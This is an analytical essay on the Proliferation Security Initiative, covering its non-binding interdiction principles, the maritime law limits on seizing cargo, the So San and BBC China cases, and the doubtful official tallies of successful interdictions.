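# The Proliferation Security Initiative as a model of security cooperation without a treaty

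## What the Proliferation Security Initiative is and what its participants promise

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a coalition of states that have publicly promised to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD), the missiles that deliver them, and the materials used to make them. President George W. Bush announced it in Krakow, Poland, on 31 May 2003, about six months after Spain and the United States stopped and then released a ship carrying North Korean missiles. More than 100 states have since endorsed the PSI by accepting the Statement of Interdiction Principles of 4 September 2003, a short document that creates no legal duties. The coalition is still active. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*, the United States and its partners said they would share more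 intelligence to keep weapons technology from Iran.

### What the weapons treaties leave open

Three treaties form the legal background. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise not to hand them over. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy their stocks. These treaties limit what a state may make, keep or pass on, but they do not give a naval captain or a customs officer any right to open a container on another country's ship.

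Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a legal analysis for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, searched the three treaties for such a right. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general duty of legal assistance between its parties, and the other two have nothing on the subject. All three also protect peaceful trade in dual-use goods, which have both legitimate and weapons uses, such as a fermenter that can grow a vaccine or a pathogen. This matters in practice because a smuggler is more likely to ship parts and equipment than a finished weapon, and such a shipment may be lawful until someone can show what the buyer wants it for. None of the three treaties covers missiles.

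### Who may stop a ship or an aircraft

Interdiction means stopping a suspect shipment in transit. A state can search a ship and seize its cargo, refuse an aircraft passage through its airspace, ground a plane that has landed to refuel, or press the owner to turn the shipment back. Whether a forcible stop is lawful depends on jurisdiction, a state's authority to make and enforce rules in a given place or over a given vessel. At sea, jurisdiction depends on where the ship is and which state's flag it flies.

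The flag state is the country where a ship is registered, which need not be the owner's country. Many owners choose a foreign register, a "flag of convenience", for its lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), a briefing for the US Congress, more than 70 percent of commercial ships are registered outside their owner's country.

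The table below summarizes Ahlström's account of the rules. The rules for the sea come mostly from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and those for the air from the 1944 Chicago Convention.

| Where the cargo is | What a state other than the flag state may do |
|---|---|
| On its land | Almost anything its own law provides for, including seizure of unlicensed exports |
| In its ports | Enforce its laws against a visiting merchant ship, board it and search it |
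| In its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | Very little while the ship is in "innocent passage", meaning continuous transit that does not harm the coastal state; a dangerous cargo does not by itself end that right |
| In its contiguous zone, up to 24 miles out | Prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws, where the breach concerns its own territory or territorial sea |
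| In its exclusive economic zone, up to 200 miles out | Control natural resources; foreign ships navigate freely |
| On the high seas, beyond all of these | Nothing without the flag state's consent, apart from a few exceptions such as piracy, the slave trade and ships without nationality |
| In its airspace | Order a civil aircraft to land, and refuse entry to government aircraft and scheduled flights; it must not fire on civil aircraft |

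Trafficking in WMD is not among the exceptions for the high seas, nor is it on the list of activities that make passage through the territorial sea non-innocent. The United States had set an awkward precedent by agreeing in a 1989 joint statement with the Soviet Union, made in another context, that the list was complete and that ships had the right of passage whatever their cargo.

A port is therefore the best place to catch a cargo, but even there the legal grounds for seizing it can be weak. In 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, in an Indian port and found missile-related goods apparently on their way to Pakistan. The officials confiscated the goods because the crew had not declared them. According to Ahlström, the Indian authorities later made clear that they would have had no grounds for seizure if the goods had been properly declared. The Congressional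 Research Service describes PSI practice as the "broken tail-light scenario". Officials look for any violation involving the ship, its papers or its owner and use it as grounds to act, just as a police officer who suspects a driver of something worse might pull the car over for a faulty light.

### The Statement, commitment by commitment

The Statement has a preamble and four numbered paragraphs. The participants commit to all of it "consistent with national legal authorities and relevant international law and frameworks" (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018). Ahlström thought the word "relevant" unfortunate because outsiders could take it to mean that the participants would decide for themselves which law applied.

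In the first paragraph, participants promise "effective measures", taken "either alone or in concert with other states", to interdict WMD, delivery systems and related materials moving to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". The scope of the promise depends largely on that last phrase, which does not refer to a list of names. It means whichever countries or entities "the PSI participants involved" decide to target for trying to develop or acquire such weapons, or for selling, receiving or helping to move them. The word "involved" means that the states taking part in a particular operation choose the targets, rather than the coalition as a whole.

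Ahlström's main objection was that this definition ignores a target's treaty obligations. A state that never signed a given treaty, and so has not violated it, can still be "of proliferation concern". Read literally, the words about developing nuclear weapons would even cover France, Britain and the United States, which helped draft the text, and only the participants' discretion excludes them. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave a narrower account in November 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, he indicated that the participants would target shipments to non-state actors and to states pursuing WMD in violation of international law. The Statement contains no such restriction.

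"Related materials" is just as open to interpretation. A government that wants to forbid its citizens to carry them needs a list, and Ahlström suggested borrowing those of the export-control groups, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But he recognized that governments drew up those lists to decide which exports need a licence, and that they are content to let most of the listed items through.

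In the second paragraph, participants promise to adopt "streamlined procedures" for exchanging information rapidly, keep classified material they receive confidential, dedicate "appropriate resources" to interdiction, and coordinate as much as they can. The paragraph sets no deadline or minimum, so a government with intelligence about a shipment still decides whether to share it and with whom.

Under the third promise, each state will review its legal powers and "work to strengthen" them "where necessary", and will work on international law "in appropriate ways". As Ahlström noted, this is a promise to make an effort. A government that reviews its export law, finds it inadequate, and tries but fails to get a bill through parliament has still kept this promise.

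The fourth paragraph is the practical one. It contains six actions, all of them under the proviso that states take them only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit" and in line with their international obligations:

1. Participants will not transport such cargoes to or from actors of concern, or help others do so, and will not allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so.
2. They will board and search ships flying their own flag on reasonable suspicion, in their own waters or beyond the territorial sea of any other state, and seize what they find. They may act on their own initiative or at the request of another state that shows "good cause".
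3. They will "seriously consider providing consent under the appropriate circumstances" when another state asks to board and search one of their ships.
4. They will take "appropriate actions" to stop or search suspect ships of any flag in their internal waters, territorial seas and contiguous zones, and will set conditions for ships using their ports, such as a search before entry.
5. They will require suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them transit in advance.
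6. Where traffickers use their ports or airfields to move a cargo from one carrier to another, they will inspect the suspect carrier and seize the cargo.

The firmness of these promises depends on whose ship is to be searched and who would search it. A state promises to search its own vessels. If a foreign navy asks to search them, the state promises only to consider the request seriously, and it may then refuse without departing from the Statement. Participants do not promise to board foreign ships on the high seas without consent. Ahlström took this omission as a possible sign that the drafters knew the legal authority for such boardings was too weak.

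He concluded that the Statement as a whole complied with the law of the sea, but had a reservation about the fourth action. That action groups together three zones, each with its own rules, and a coastal state that stopped a foreign ship in innocent passage merely because of its cargo could well be breaking the law. Whether the action is lawful therefore depends on how a government interprets the word "appropriate".

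The PSI also covers only commercial transport, because government ships and aircraft have immunity. The six actions do not mention this limit. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pakistani C-130, a military transport plane, that reportedly collected missiles in North Korea in the summer of 2002. No PSI state could lawfully have intercepted it.

### "An activity not an organization"

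The founding states accurately described the PSI as "an activity not an organization". NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, an overview by an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it a partnership without a treaty, an organisational framework or permanent staff. It has no secretariat or common budget, and each government pays for its own activities. The Statement has no clauses on voting, reporting, settling disputes or leaving. Since 2007, however, an American law has required the US government to report its three-year plans for PSI activities to Congress.

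According to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*, endorsing states do not meet regularly as a body. NTI's chronology lists large political meetings on the initiative's fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth anniversaries, and few in between.

At a meeting in Lisbon in March 2004, PSI participants drew up a list of steps for newcomers. A state should endorse the Statement publicly, review its laws and tell the others what powers it has, and identify ships, aircraft, police or information it could contribute. It should also name a contact point that other governments can call with an interdiction request, and set up a domestic procedure for handling such requests. The contact point may be the most useful item on the list, because a ship can leave port or change its flag while governments are still working out whom to call. The Congressional Research Service says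 that states are "encouraged" to take these steps, so a state can endorse the Statement and do little else.

A Core Group ran the initiative at first. Its 11 original members were the United States, Japan, Australia and eight European countries (Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Portugal, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands). They wrote the Statement over the summer of 2003. Canada, Norway and Singapore had joined by March 2004, and Russia followed that May. The group then grew into the Operational Experts Group (OEG), which took over leadership. Its members send military officers, police, intelligence staff, lawyers and diplomats, who plan exercises, compare legal problems and train other endorsing states.

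The size of the OEG is slightly uncertain. The Proliferation Security Initiative's general page gives the number as 21, but its *Operational Experts Group* page names 20 states, and Russia is not one of them. In October 2022 Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an OEG meeting in Rome. *Moscow protests Italy’s move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the foreign ministry's spokeswoman insisting that Russia was as full a member as Italy. Perhaps it was, but the initiative has no charter, so she had no rule to appeal to when the host decided whom to invite.

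Much of the participants' shared work consists of exercises. Deep Sabre II, which Singapore hosted in October 2009, was typical. According to NTI, 19 PSI states took part with about 2,000 personnel, 18 ships and eight aircraft. Officials first talked through a scenario. Naval crews then practised intercepting a merchant vessel, and civilian agencies searched it after it was diverted to port. The hand-over from navy to customs is worth rehearsing because civilian agencies usually hold the power to seize cargo.

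The participants' promises are political commitments. A legal commitment is one that states intend to be binding under international law. If one of them breaks it, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and in some cases can take it to court. A state that breaks a political commitment may lose its partners' trust, but it has committed no legal wrong. Treaties need little formality, and Ahlström explains that the test is whether the parties intended to be legally bound. He found no specific declaration by the Core Group on this, so he inferred the answer from the wording, above all from the steady use of "commitments" where a treaty would have "obligations", and from the deference to what domestic law already allowed. At their meeting in Brisbane in July 2003, the participants had spoken of a "collective political commitment".

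Ahlström guessed that they chose this form for speed. Treaty negotiations are slow, and many governments would have needed parliamentary approval. The Statement appeared just over three months after Bush's speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, supporters hold that the exercises and agreements have since created an expectation of cooperation that improves interdiction, while early critics doubted that states would take part evenly or keep the effort going without a formal framework.

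The Law of the Sea Convention allows a warship to board a foreign vessel on the high seas if a treaty between the states concerned grants that right. The Initiative's Statement of Interdiction Principles is not a treaty, so it gives endorsing states no new powers to board each other's vessels. To get those powers, the United States had to negotiate binding ship-boarding agreements with individual flag states.

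## The So San, 2002, and the founding of the initiative

### The boarding and the release

In late 2002 American intelligence tracked a freighter, the So San, from shortly after it left port in North Korea. US officials believed it was carrying missiles to the Middle East but did not know, or did not say, who would receive them. In *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, a report for the magazine Arms Control Today, Kerr took their remarks about the "ultimate destination" as a reference to Iraq, which the United States invaded about three months later.

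The United States asked Spain to act because Spanish warships were already patrolling the Arabian Sea as part of a multinational force. On 9 December the Spanish frigate Navarra ordered the freighter to stop, but the freighter's captain sped up. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new doctrine and a Scud bust*, Spain's defence minister said the frigate then fired on the ship. Spanish forces boarded it by helicopter.

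The searchers looked under sacks of cement and found 15 Scuds (short-range ballistic missiles of Soviet design), 15 conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidizer for rocket engines. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a sympathetic history by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, also lists 85 barrels of unidentified chemicals. The missiles and the acid were not on the ship's manifest. Spain handed the freighter to the US Navy, which escorted it towards the American base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

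The legality of the boarding depended on the ship's flag. US officials said that the ship flew no flag and that its name and markings had been obscured, and a warship may board a ship without nationality. But Ahlström noted that the So San was on Cambodia's register and that sources disagreed about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. If it was, Spain would normally have needed Cambodia's consent to board.

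Two days after the boarding, Yemen wrote to Washington to protest, saying it had bought the missiles for its own defence and would not pass them on. Yemen had promised the United States in 2001, and again in August 2002, to stop buying North Korean missiles, but it explained in the letter that the contracts dated from before those promises. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that Yemen's embassy in Washington had earlier denied buying Scuds from North Korea. When a reporter asked about such a denial, the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said he did not think the report was accurate.

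Vice President Dick Cheney telephoned Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, and Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the foreign minister. The White House released the ship with all its cargo that same day, 11 December, and the missiles reached Yemen on the 14th. According to Yemen's state news agency, quoted in The Independent's *US hands over seized Scud missiles to Yemen* (2002), Cheney told Saleh that Bush had ordered the missiles' return. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Releases Ship With Scuds* (2002) reported that Washington had obtained a new promise from Yemen to stop buying missiles before releasing the ship.

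The release baffled the Spanish authorities, who apparently thought the false manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded an apology and compensation. The timing was also bad for the White House, which only the day before had published a national strategy on weapons of mass destruction that described "effective interdiction" as a critical part of American policy.

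### Law or politics

The White House's official explanation was based on law. In *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), Fleischer said the United States had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize" the missiles, because international law did not forbid Yemen from accepting them. This was correct as an account of the treaties. The Missile Technology Control Regime, in which supplier states coordinate limits on missile exports, is voluntary, and neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to it. Fleischer added that hiding the missiles under cement was not in itself a violation.

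But in the same briefing he also gave a different kind of reason, that Yemen was a partner in the war on terrorism and had given assurances about the missiles. If they had been going to a "rogue regime", he said, "that would have been a different matter". The distinction could have been a legal one for Iraq, which had been under a UN arms embargo since 1990. Iran is a better test, because it was under no such embargo in 2002. According to Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair*, several experts quoted in the Washington Post thought that the ship had been breaking various laws, and that the United States would almost certainly have found a technicality to confiscate the cargo if the customer had been Iran.

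The experts may have been too confident about the technicality. Spain's reasoning resembled India's in the Ku Wol San case, but the Ku Wol San was in an Indian port, where Indian customs law applied. The So San was on the high seas, and it is much less clear whose law its manifest broke. The law was probably uncertain enough to argue either way, and the US government probably did not want to argue it against Yemen. If so, the release was a political decision with a respectable legal justification.

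The two explanations call for different remedies. If the obstacle was the law, governments needed a new rule that banned missile shipments or allowed warships to seize them. Fleischer hinted at such a rule when he said that the international rules on missiles might need "a second look". If the obstacle was political, a new rule would have changed little. Spain and the United States had stopped a ship by force before deciding what to do if the cargo belonged to a friendly country, and they lacked an agreement on targets and procedures.

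The PSI mainly helps participants coordinate, by giving them a way to consult and to find out in advance which of them has the power to act. But it would not have supplied the authority that Fleischer said was missing, and participants could still choose to let a partner's missiles through. In *U.S. Pushes Initiative to Block Shipments of WMD, Missiles*, a summer 2003 report in Arms Control Today, Boese already doubted that the PSI would prevent another So San.

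### The review in Washington

The Bush administration had recently set up a committee of assistant-secretary-level officials to work solely on interdiction. National Security Council staff led the committee, which began a "lessons learned" study of the So San and then proposed "rules of the road" for stopping ships. The White House decided that the subject deserved a presidential initiative. This account comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which relied partly on unnamed interviewees. The reasoning behind the choices is better documented because officials later explained it in public, though naturally in favourable terms.

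The Council on Foreign Relations credits John Bolton with the decision to invite a few like-minded countries instead of negotiating among all 192 members of the United Nations. This saved time, and Bolton gave another practical reason in Arms Control Today's *Interview With John Bolton*, from November 2003. He expected most interdictions to take place within national territory, where governments' powers are strongest. On that view, the So San was an unusual case, and a scheme designed around it would have neglected the ports and airfields where officials could already act. A US Coast Guard official similarly told Boese in June 2003 that the main purpose was to get countries to use the laws they had and to "identify gaps".

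Bolton admitted there were gaps. He said the 11 founding governments had discussed seeking further authority, possibly through a Security Council resolution, but had decided not to ask for one yet. The Council, he said, usually granted enforcement powers against a particular country over a particular problem, whereas the PSI was meant to apply everywhere. A Democratic congressional aide told Boese that the result would be a "useful tool but inadequate", because national laws could do little about trade through international waters or airspace. Another weakness, in Boese's view, was that smugglers could route their cargoes through countries outside the group.

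The So San also showed that publicity can undermine an interdiction. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the operation collapsed after the press reported it, and Yemen claimed the missiles only then. A government may accept losing a cargo quietly but not once the seizure is in the newspapers. Publicity is also a problem for partners, since a state that helps to stop a neighbour's shipment may not want the neighbour to know.

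This is probably partly why the initiative told few people about its operations. Bolton said in the interview that some interdictions had taken place since the launch, but refused to describe them or say how many. He explained that much of the work would go through intelligence and police channels, and that disclosing successes could do more harm than good. Secrecy before an operation had a simpler justification. Fleischer said nobody had asked North Korea or Yemen about the So San's cargo in advance because people shipping weapons to a rogue regime would hardly have "fessed up if they got a phone call".

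### From Krakow to Paris

In his Krakow speech of 31 May 2003, Bush said that when weapons of mass destruction were in transit "we must have the means and authority to seize them". He announced that the United States and some close allies, including Poland, had begun working on "new agreements" to search planes and ships. Ahlström observed that this amounted to admitting that the necessary authority did not yet exist. Bush did not define a "suspect cargo" or say where governments could seize one. Within two weeks the participants had adopted a more modest aim.

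Of the ten governments that joined the United States, eight were fellow members of NATO and two, Australia and Japan, were bilateral allies. Three of the 11 founders had permanent seats on the Security Council. The two permanent members outside the group, Russia and China, both bordered North Korea. Panama was also absent, although about 11 percent of the world's registered cargo ships flew its flag in 2002. The founders seem to have been chosen for how easily they could agree and how much they could contribute, rather than to cover the smuggling routes. Bolton said that he was "not looking for large diplomatic meetings" and wanted countries able to carry out more interdictions.

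How much the allies knew beforehand is unclear. An interviewee told the National Institute for Public Policy that several learned of the proposal shortly before the speech. But two European diplomats told Boese in June that governments had been discussing the general idea for months and were, in many ways, already carrying it out. Bolton told Congress on 4 June that governments had seized two shipments in the previous two months believed to be bound for North Korea's weapons programmes, and he credited France and Germany with stopping one. Both accounts may be true, since allies already cooperating on interdictions could still have been surprised by a named presidential initiative.

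Spain volunteered to host the first meeting, held in Madrid on 12 June. It produced little in writing beyond an agreement that each state would "assess existing national authorities". According to Bolton, the participants also decided not to redraw the lists of controlled goods and to ask the existing export-control groups to strengthen their own rules. This helps explain why the Statement of Interdiction Principles has no list of "related materials".

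The Brisbane meeting of 9 and 10 July was more concrete. The participants explicitly extended the plan to land and air, agreed to hold exercises with both military and civilian forces, and promised to improve intelligence sharing. The Statement names no country, but Bolton said the participants also named North Korea and Iran as states of particular concern.

The delegations already had a draft statement of principles when they reached Paris. The US State Department said on 2 September, in a reply published in Scoop's *Nonproliferation Initiative Talks Being Held in Paris* (2003), that the meeting would work on the statement's "further development". The delegations agreed on the text and released it on 4 September.

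The announcements that accompanied the Statement differed in emphasis. Both appear in the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Meeting, Paris, September 3-4*. The French chair recalled that the Security Council had primary responsibility for international peace and security, whereas the White House announcement did not mention the Council. Because the Statement was a short political text, both governments could sign up without resolving that difference. It also left out the most contentious legal claim of the period, a right of pre-emptive self-defence. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned that the scheme could make the world less stable if the United States succeeded in adding such a right.

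The Statement also did not create a joint intelligence group, although an interdiction usually starts with intelligence. Bolton said in November that the intelligence services of the 11 countries had met and made "a lot of progress" on sharing information quickly. He was the chief American negotiator and was promoting the initiative, so his claim is weak evidence of how well the sharing worked.

### Why the text took only 96 days

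The founders published the Statement 96 days after the Krakow speech. The National Institute for Public Policy calls the 12-day gap between the speech and the Madrid meeting "blinding speed for any multilateral undertaking". Counting from the speech slightly overstates how fast the founders moved, because it leaves out the 173 days between the boarding of the So San and the speech, when the Americans were reviewing the case and allies were already discussing the idea. Even so, 11 governments agreed on a common text in one summer.

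The participants' small number and existing alliances clearly helped, as did the rank of their negotiators. Foreign ministries sent their political directors or officials of similar standing, who had wide latitude to settle wording and mostly knew one another from the G-8 or the European Union. The evidence for this comes largely from people close to the talks, who may have overrated senior diplomats' role. It is easier to confirm that a draft existed before the Paris meeting, because the State Department mentioned it at the time, but the public record does not show who wrote it or how much the other participants changed it.

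The most important cause was probably the one Ahlström suggested, that the initiative was non-binding and needed no ratification. Over the same period, states were discussing WMD amendments to a binding convention on crimes at sea, and they were still discussing them when Bolton gave his interview two months after Paris.

Another coalition could easily copy the draft and the non-binding form if it didn't need new legal powers. It could also start with a few allies, though this works best when they control most of what the coalition needs. In shipping they did not, so the founders had to begin recruiting flag states and transit ports almost as soon as they finished the text. Another coalition would find it harder to attract senior negotiators, who came because a president had publicly announced the initiative after an embarrassing failure that his officials did not want to repeat.

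The founders already had customs services, navies and laws that allowed them to search ships in their ports or under their own flags, and this may be the most difficult condition to reproduce. The Statement called for them to use those powers more actively and together. Governments in a field where such powers do not yet exist could sign a similar text just as quickly, but they would have to pass the laws before they could stop anything.

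## The BBC China, 2003, and the unverified record of interdictions

### From Dubai to Taranto

The PSI had its best-known success about a month after its founders released the Statement of Interdiction Principles. In early October 2003 the United States and Britain approached Germany and Italy about the BBC China, a freighter carrying parts for gas centrifuges to Libya. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Libya wanted them for a secret weapons programme and was buying from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

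Khan's network had made the parts at a secret factory in Malaysia and sent them through Dubai. The National Institute for Public Policy lists other branches of the network in South Africa and Mali, and major participants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and Turkey. No single government had authority over all these places or over the cargo's entire route.

The ship passed through the Suez Canal into the Mediterranean. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States reportedly asked the German shipping company to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it and found the parts.

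Sources disagree about Germany's legal position. The National Institute for Public Policy describes the BBC China as German-flagged, which would have given Germany authority over it at sea. The Congressional Research Service describes it only as German-owned, which would have limited Germany to putting pressure on the company. The difference mattered little because Italy could search the ship in port whatever its flag, so no country had to test the law of the high seas, as Spain had with the So San.

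Libya was also easier to refuse than Yemen, because it had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons. American officials did not discuss the seizure publicly until after Libya had announced, in December 2003, that it would give up its weapons programmes, so the four governments had time to act before anyone could protest.

### Whose operation it was

American officials soon claimed the seizure as a success for the PSI. On 31 December 2003 a State Department spokesman said it showed that the initiative was "robust, producing results". Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth".

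In *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005), Boese contrasted these statements with the account of John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure. Wolf told Arms Control Today on 25 May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track and uncover Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation".

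The official account changed within days. On 27 May Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure "a very important success" of the initiative, and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. On 31 May, at an event for the PSI's second anniversary, she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been "at an early stage back then". A few days later Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, told Boese that it was "impossible to say" whether an interdiction by several PSI countries was a PSI interdiction, and that the government would regard any such operation as a success for the PSI. That rule credits the PSI even with operations that its participants would have carried out without it.

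Supporters point more specifically to the response of Germany and Italy, which, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, agreed readily and immediately cited their responsibilities under the PSI. A German official told the institute that his government had gone through no particular decision process, because officials noted that they had just committed themselves to exactly this kind of action. A former American official conceded that much of the cooperation used existing bilateral channels but thought the PSI had supplied a "critical international diplomatic framework". Even so, the institute, whose account was written by people who helped create the PSI, admits that it is "difficult to say" whether the interdiction would have happened without the initiative.

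The German official's testimony is useful, but he is anonymous and spoke more than five years after the event, to people with a stake in the answer. Wolf seems more disinterested. He had left the government and thought well of the PSI, calling it a "very important initiative if made to work".

Both accounts may be right. Wolf described how the United States and its partners learned about the cargo, and the German official described how Berlin responded to the request. If the PSI helped, it did so because the officials who received the request had recently made a promise that covered it. A quick answer could have been valuable because the ship was already under way. The PSI had little else to offer in October 2003. Its participants had held their first exercise only the month before, the Operational Experts Group first met separately in December, and the Lisbon list of steps for newcomers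 dates from the following March.

Boese points out, however, that Germany had stopped such shipments before the PSI existed. Two close allies were also telling Germany that a ship was carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. It would probably have agreed without the PSI, though perhaps more slowly.

### Whether the seizure disarmed Libya

Officials also made the larger claim that the seizure led Libya to disarm. John Bolton said in July 2004 that it was critical in convincing Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, "that we knew what he was doing", and in September that it had "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in the decision. Rice said more cautiously that it had "probably" helped. The National Institute for Public Policy calls the seizure a major factor, but its source is a book by Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, who also wrote the preface to the institute's study.

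Bolton's explanation is plausible. A leader who loses a secret shipment learns that foreign intelligence services can see into his supply chain, and that further denials are unlikely to work. This fits the account of Paula DeSutter, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, who said that after the seizure Libya let in the first Americans and made the admissions that ended its programmes.

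The New York Sun's *Anti-WMD Program's Architect Questions Its Effectiveness* describes the BBC China seizure as leverage for American negotiators, which suggests that talks with Libya had already begun. If so, Gaddafi was considering a deal before he lost the centrifuge parts, and the seizure may have affected how much he admitted, or how soon, more than whether he would disarm. Libya also faced other pressures that year, including the American invasion of Iraq in the spring, so the timing doesn't show how much the seizure contributed. The officials quoted here all served in the administration that was claiming the success, and none of them could observe Gaddafi's reasoning.

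The PSI deserves credit for Libya's disarmament only if the seizure changed Gaddafi's mind and the PSI made the seizure possible. The first is plausible but unproven, and the second is doubtful. The claim that the seizure helped break up Khan's network has a similar problem. According to Wolf, governments found the shipment because they were already uncovering the network.

### Official totals

For most other interdictions, the public has only totals from American officials. On 31 May 2005 Rice said the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in the previous nine months. Joseph, by then an under secretary of state, said in June 2006 that partners had worked together "on roughly two dozen separate occasions" between April 2005 and April 2006. The next month he said the PSI had "played a key role in helping to interdict more than 30 shipments". John Rood, the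 acting under secretary, spoke in May 2008 of "dozens of successful interdictions". In April 2009 an unnamed former senior official told the National Institute for Public Policy that there had been about 50.

These numbers do not form a consistent series. Rice's 11 and Joseph's two dozen add up to about 35, which fits the figure of "more than 30" by July 2006. But if the total was about 50 in April 2009, participants had carried out at most about 20 more interdictions in almost three years, after two dozen in a single year. Either the pace had fallen by more than two-thirds or the speakers were counting different things.

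Different definitions are the more likely explanation. The former official counted only operations that the participants had consciously connected with the PSI, while others were less strict. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (2008) quotes an American official at a briefing that June who defined a success as when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". Officials at the same briefing said that participants kept some operations secret from one another, so even the US government could not have compiled a complete list.

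The Congressional Research Service cites no total later than July 2006 in its 2018 discussion of how to measure the PSI's success. It also writes that "the need to attribute an operation to PSI appears to have receded".

At the 2005 anniversary event, Denmark's ambassador to Washington claimed that missile shipments had "fallen significantly in the lifetime of PSI". Such a fall would be better evidence of success than any number of seizures, but Boese's report of the remark includes no supporting figures.

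### Five cases from 2005 to 2007

The US government gave more detail in May 2008, when it described five interdictions to foreign officials at the PSI's fifth-anniversary conference. It later sent the briefing paper to some non-governmental groups, and Boese published a summary. The paper did not name most of the countries that acted.

| Date | Goods and destination | What happened | Legal basis |
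|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran, usable in its heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip | National export law |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran, reportedly usable in missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them to the supplier's country | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers for Syria, usable in missile testing | Port authorities seized the equipment and returned it to the United States, where it came from | Not given |
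| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, usable in rocket propellant | An Asian government sent it back to the country of origin | Security Council Resolution 1737 |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back | A country refused the plane passage through its airspace, and the flight did not take place | Security Council Resolution 1718 |

In all five cases, officials refused a licence or an overflight, or stopped goods on their own territory, roughly as Bolton had predicted in 2003. None involved boarding a ship at sea. Including the last case also means counting a journey that never happened, and the same problem arises with ships that turn back.

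The cases are specific enough to show that governments stopped goods, but they are much weaker evidence that the PSI was the reason. In four of the five, the transaction already conflicted with a Security Council resolution or the exporter's own law. Boese concluded that it was "unknowable" whether states would have cooperated to stop those four without the PSI.

Interdictions also differ in what happens to the goods. David Wurmser, the "architect" in The New York Sun's headline, compared the BBC China with a Syrian case that Stephen Hadley, then the national security adviser, had described at the conference. Wurmser asked who controlled the material at the end of each. Western governments had Libya's centrifuge parts, while the goods in the Syrian case went back to their country of origin. His question matters because a supplier who gets his goods back can try again by another route. But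 Hadley's example appears to be the February 2007 shipment, which went back to the United States, so the objection applies better to the steel plates and the sodium perchlorate.

### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first reported on the PSI in September 2006. That report is secret, but later ones repeat its recommendations that the State and Defense departments establish clear procedures and indicators of results, and develop a strategy for resolving problems with interdictions. The departments disagreed, for reasons that also remain secret. In 2007 Congress passed a law calling on them to follow the recommendations anyway.

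The next audit, GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008), found that no agency had indicators to measure the results of its PSI work. The State Department said it looked at the number of endorsing states and ship-boarding agreements, and at the number and complexity of exercises. GAO replied that these also depended on other governments, so they were hard to attribute to American efforts. The State Department also declined to write a single strategy for problems that arise after an interdiction, such as compensation for seized cargo, because it had to handle each case individually. GAO answered that the same problems kept recurring.

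Four years later little had changed. GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) counted 22 PSI activities with American participation over three fiscal years, and found it unclear how much they had improved anyone's ability to stop shipments. The State Department's indicator was "An Effective Global Network Countering WMD Proliferation-Related Trafficking", but the department changed its measures for this from year to year. It missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing states, then set no target for 2010 or 2011. The FBI used participation in at least one exercise a year as a performance indicator, and could not find its evaluation of a workshop it had sponsored in Budapest in 2009.

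Officials also told GAO that carrying out interdictions was outside the scope of the PSI, which existed to build the capacity for them. They said they could not credit successful interdictions to PSI activities, partly because many other programmes had the same aim. In 2005, by contrast, the secretary of state had marked the PSI's anniversary by announcing 11 successes. The later position is more careful and is consistent with what Wolf had said about the BBC China. If it is right, the totals officials gave between 2005 and 2008 are not evidence that the PSI works.

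GAO also suggested judging the PSI by tracing each activity through to its effects. For a course for foreign officials on gaps in their countries' interdiction laws, for example, an agency could record what it spent, how many people attended and what they learned, and then check whether their governments passed stronger laws. It could also describe benefits it could not quantify and other programmes that might explain the change.

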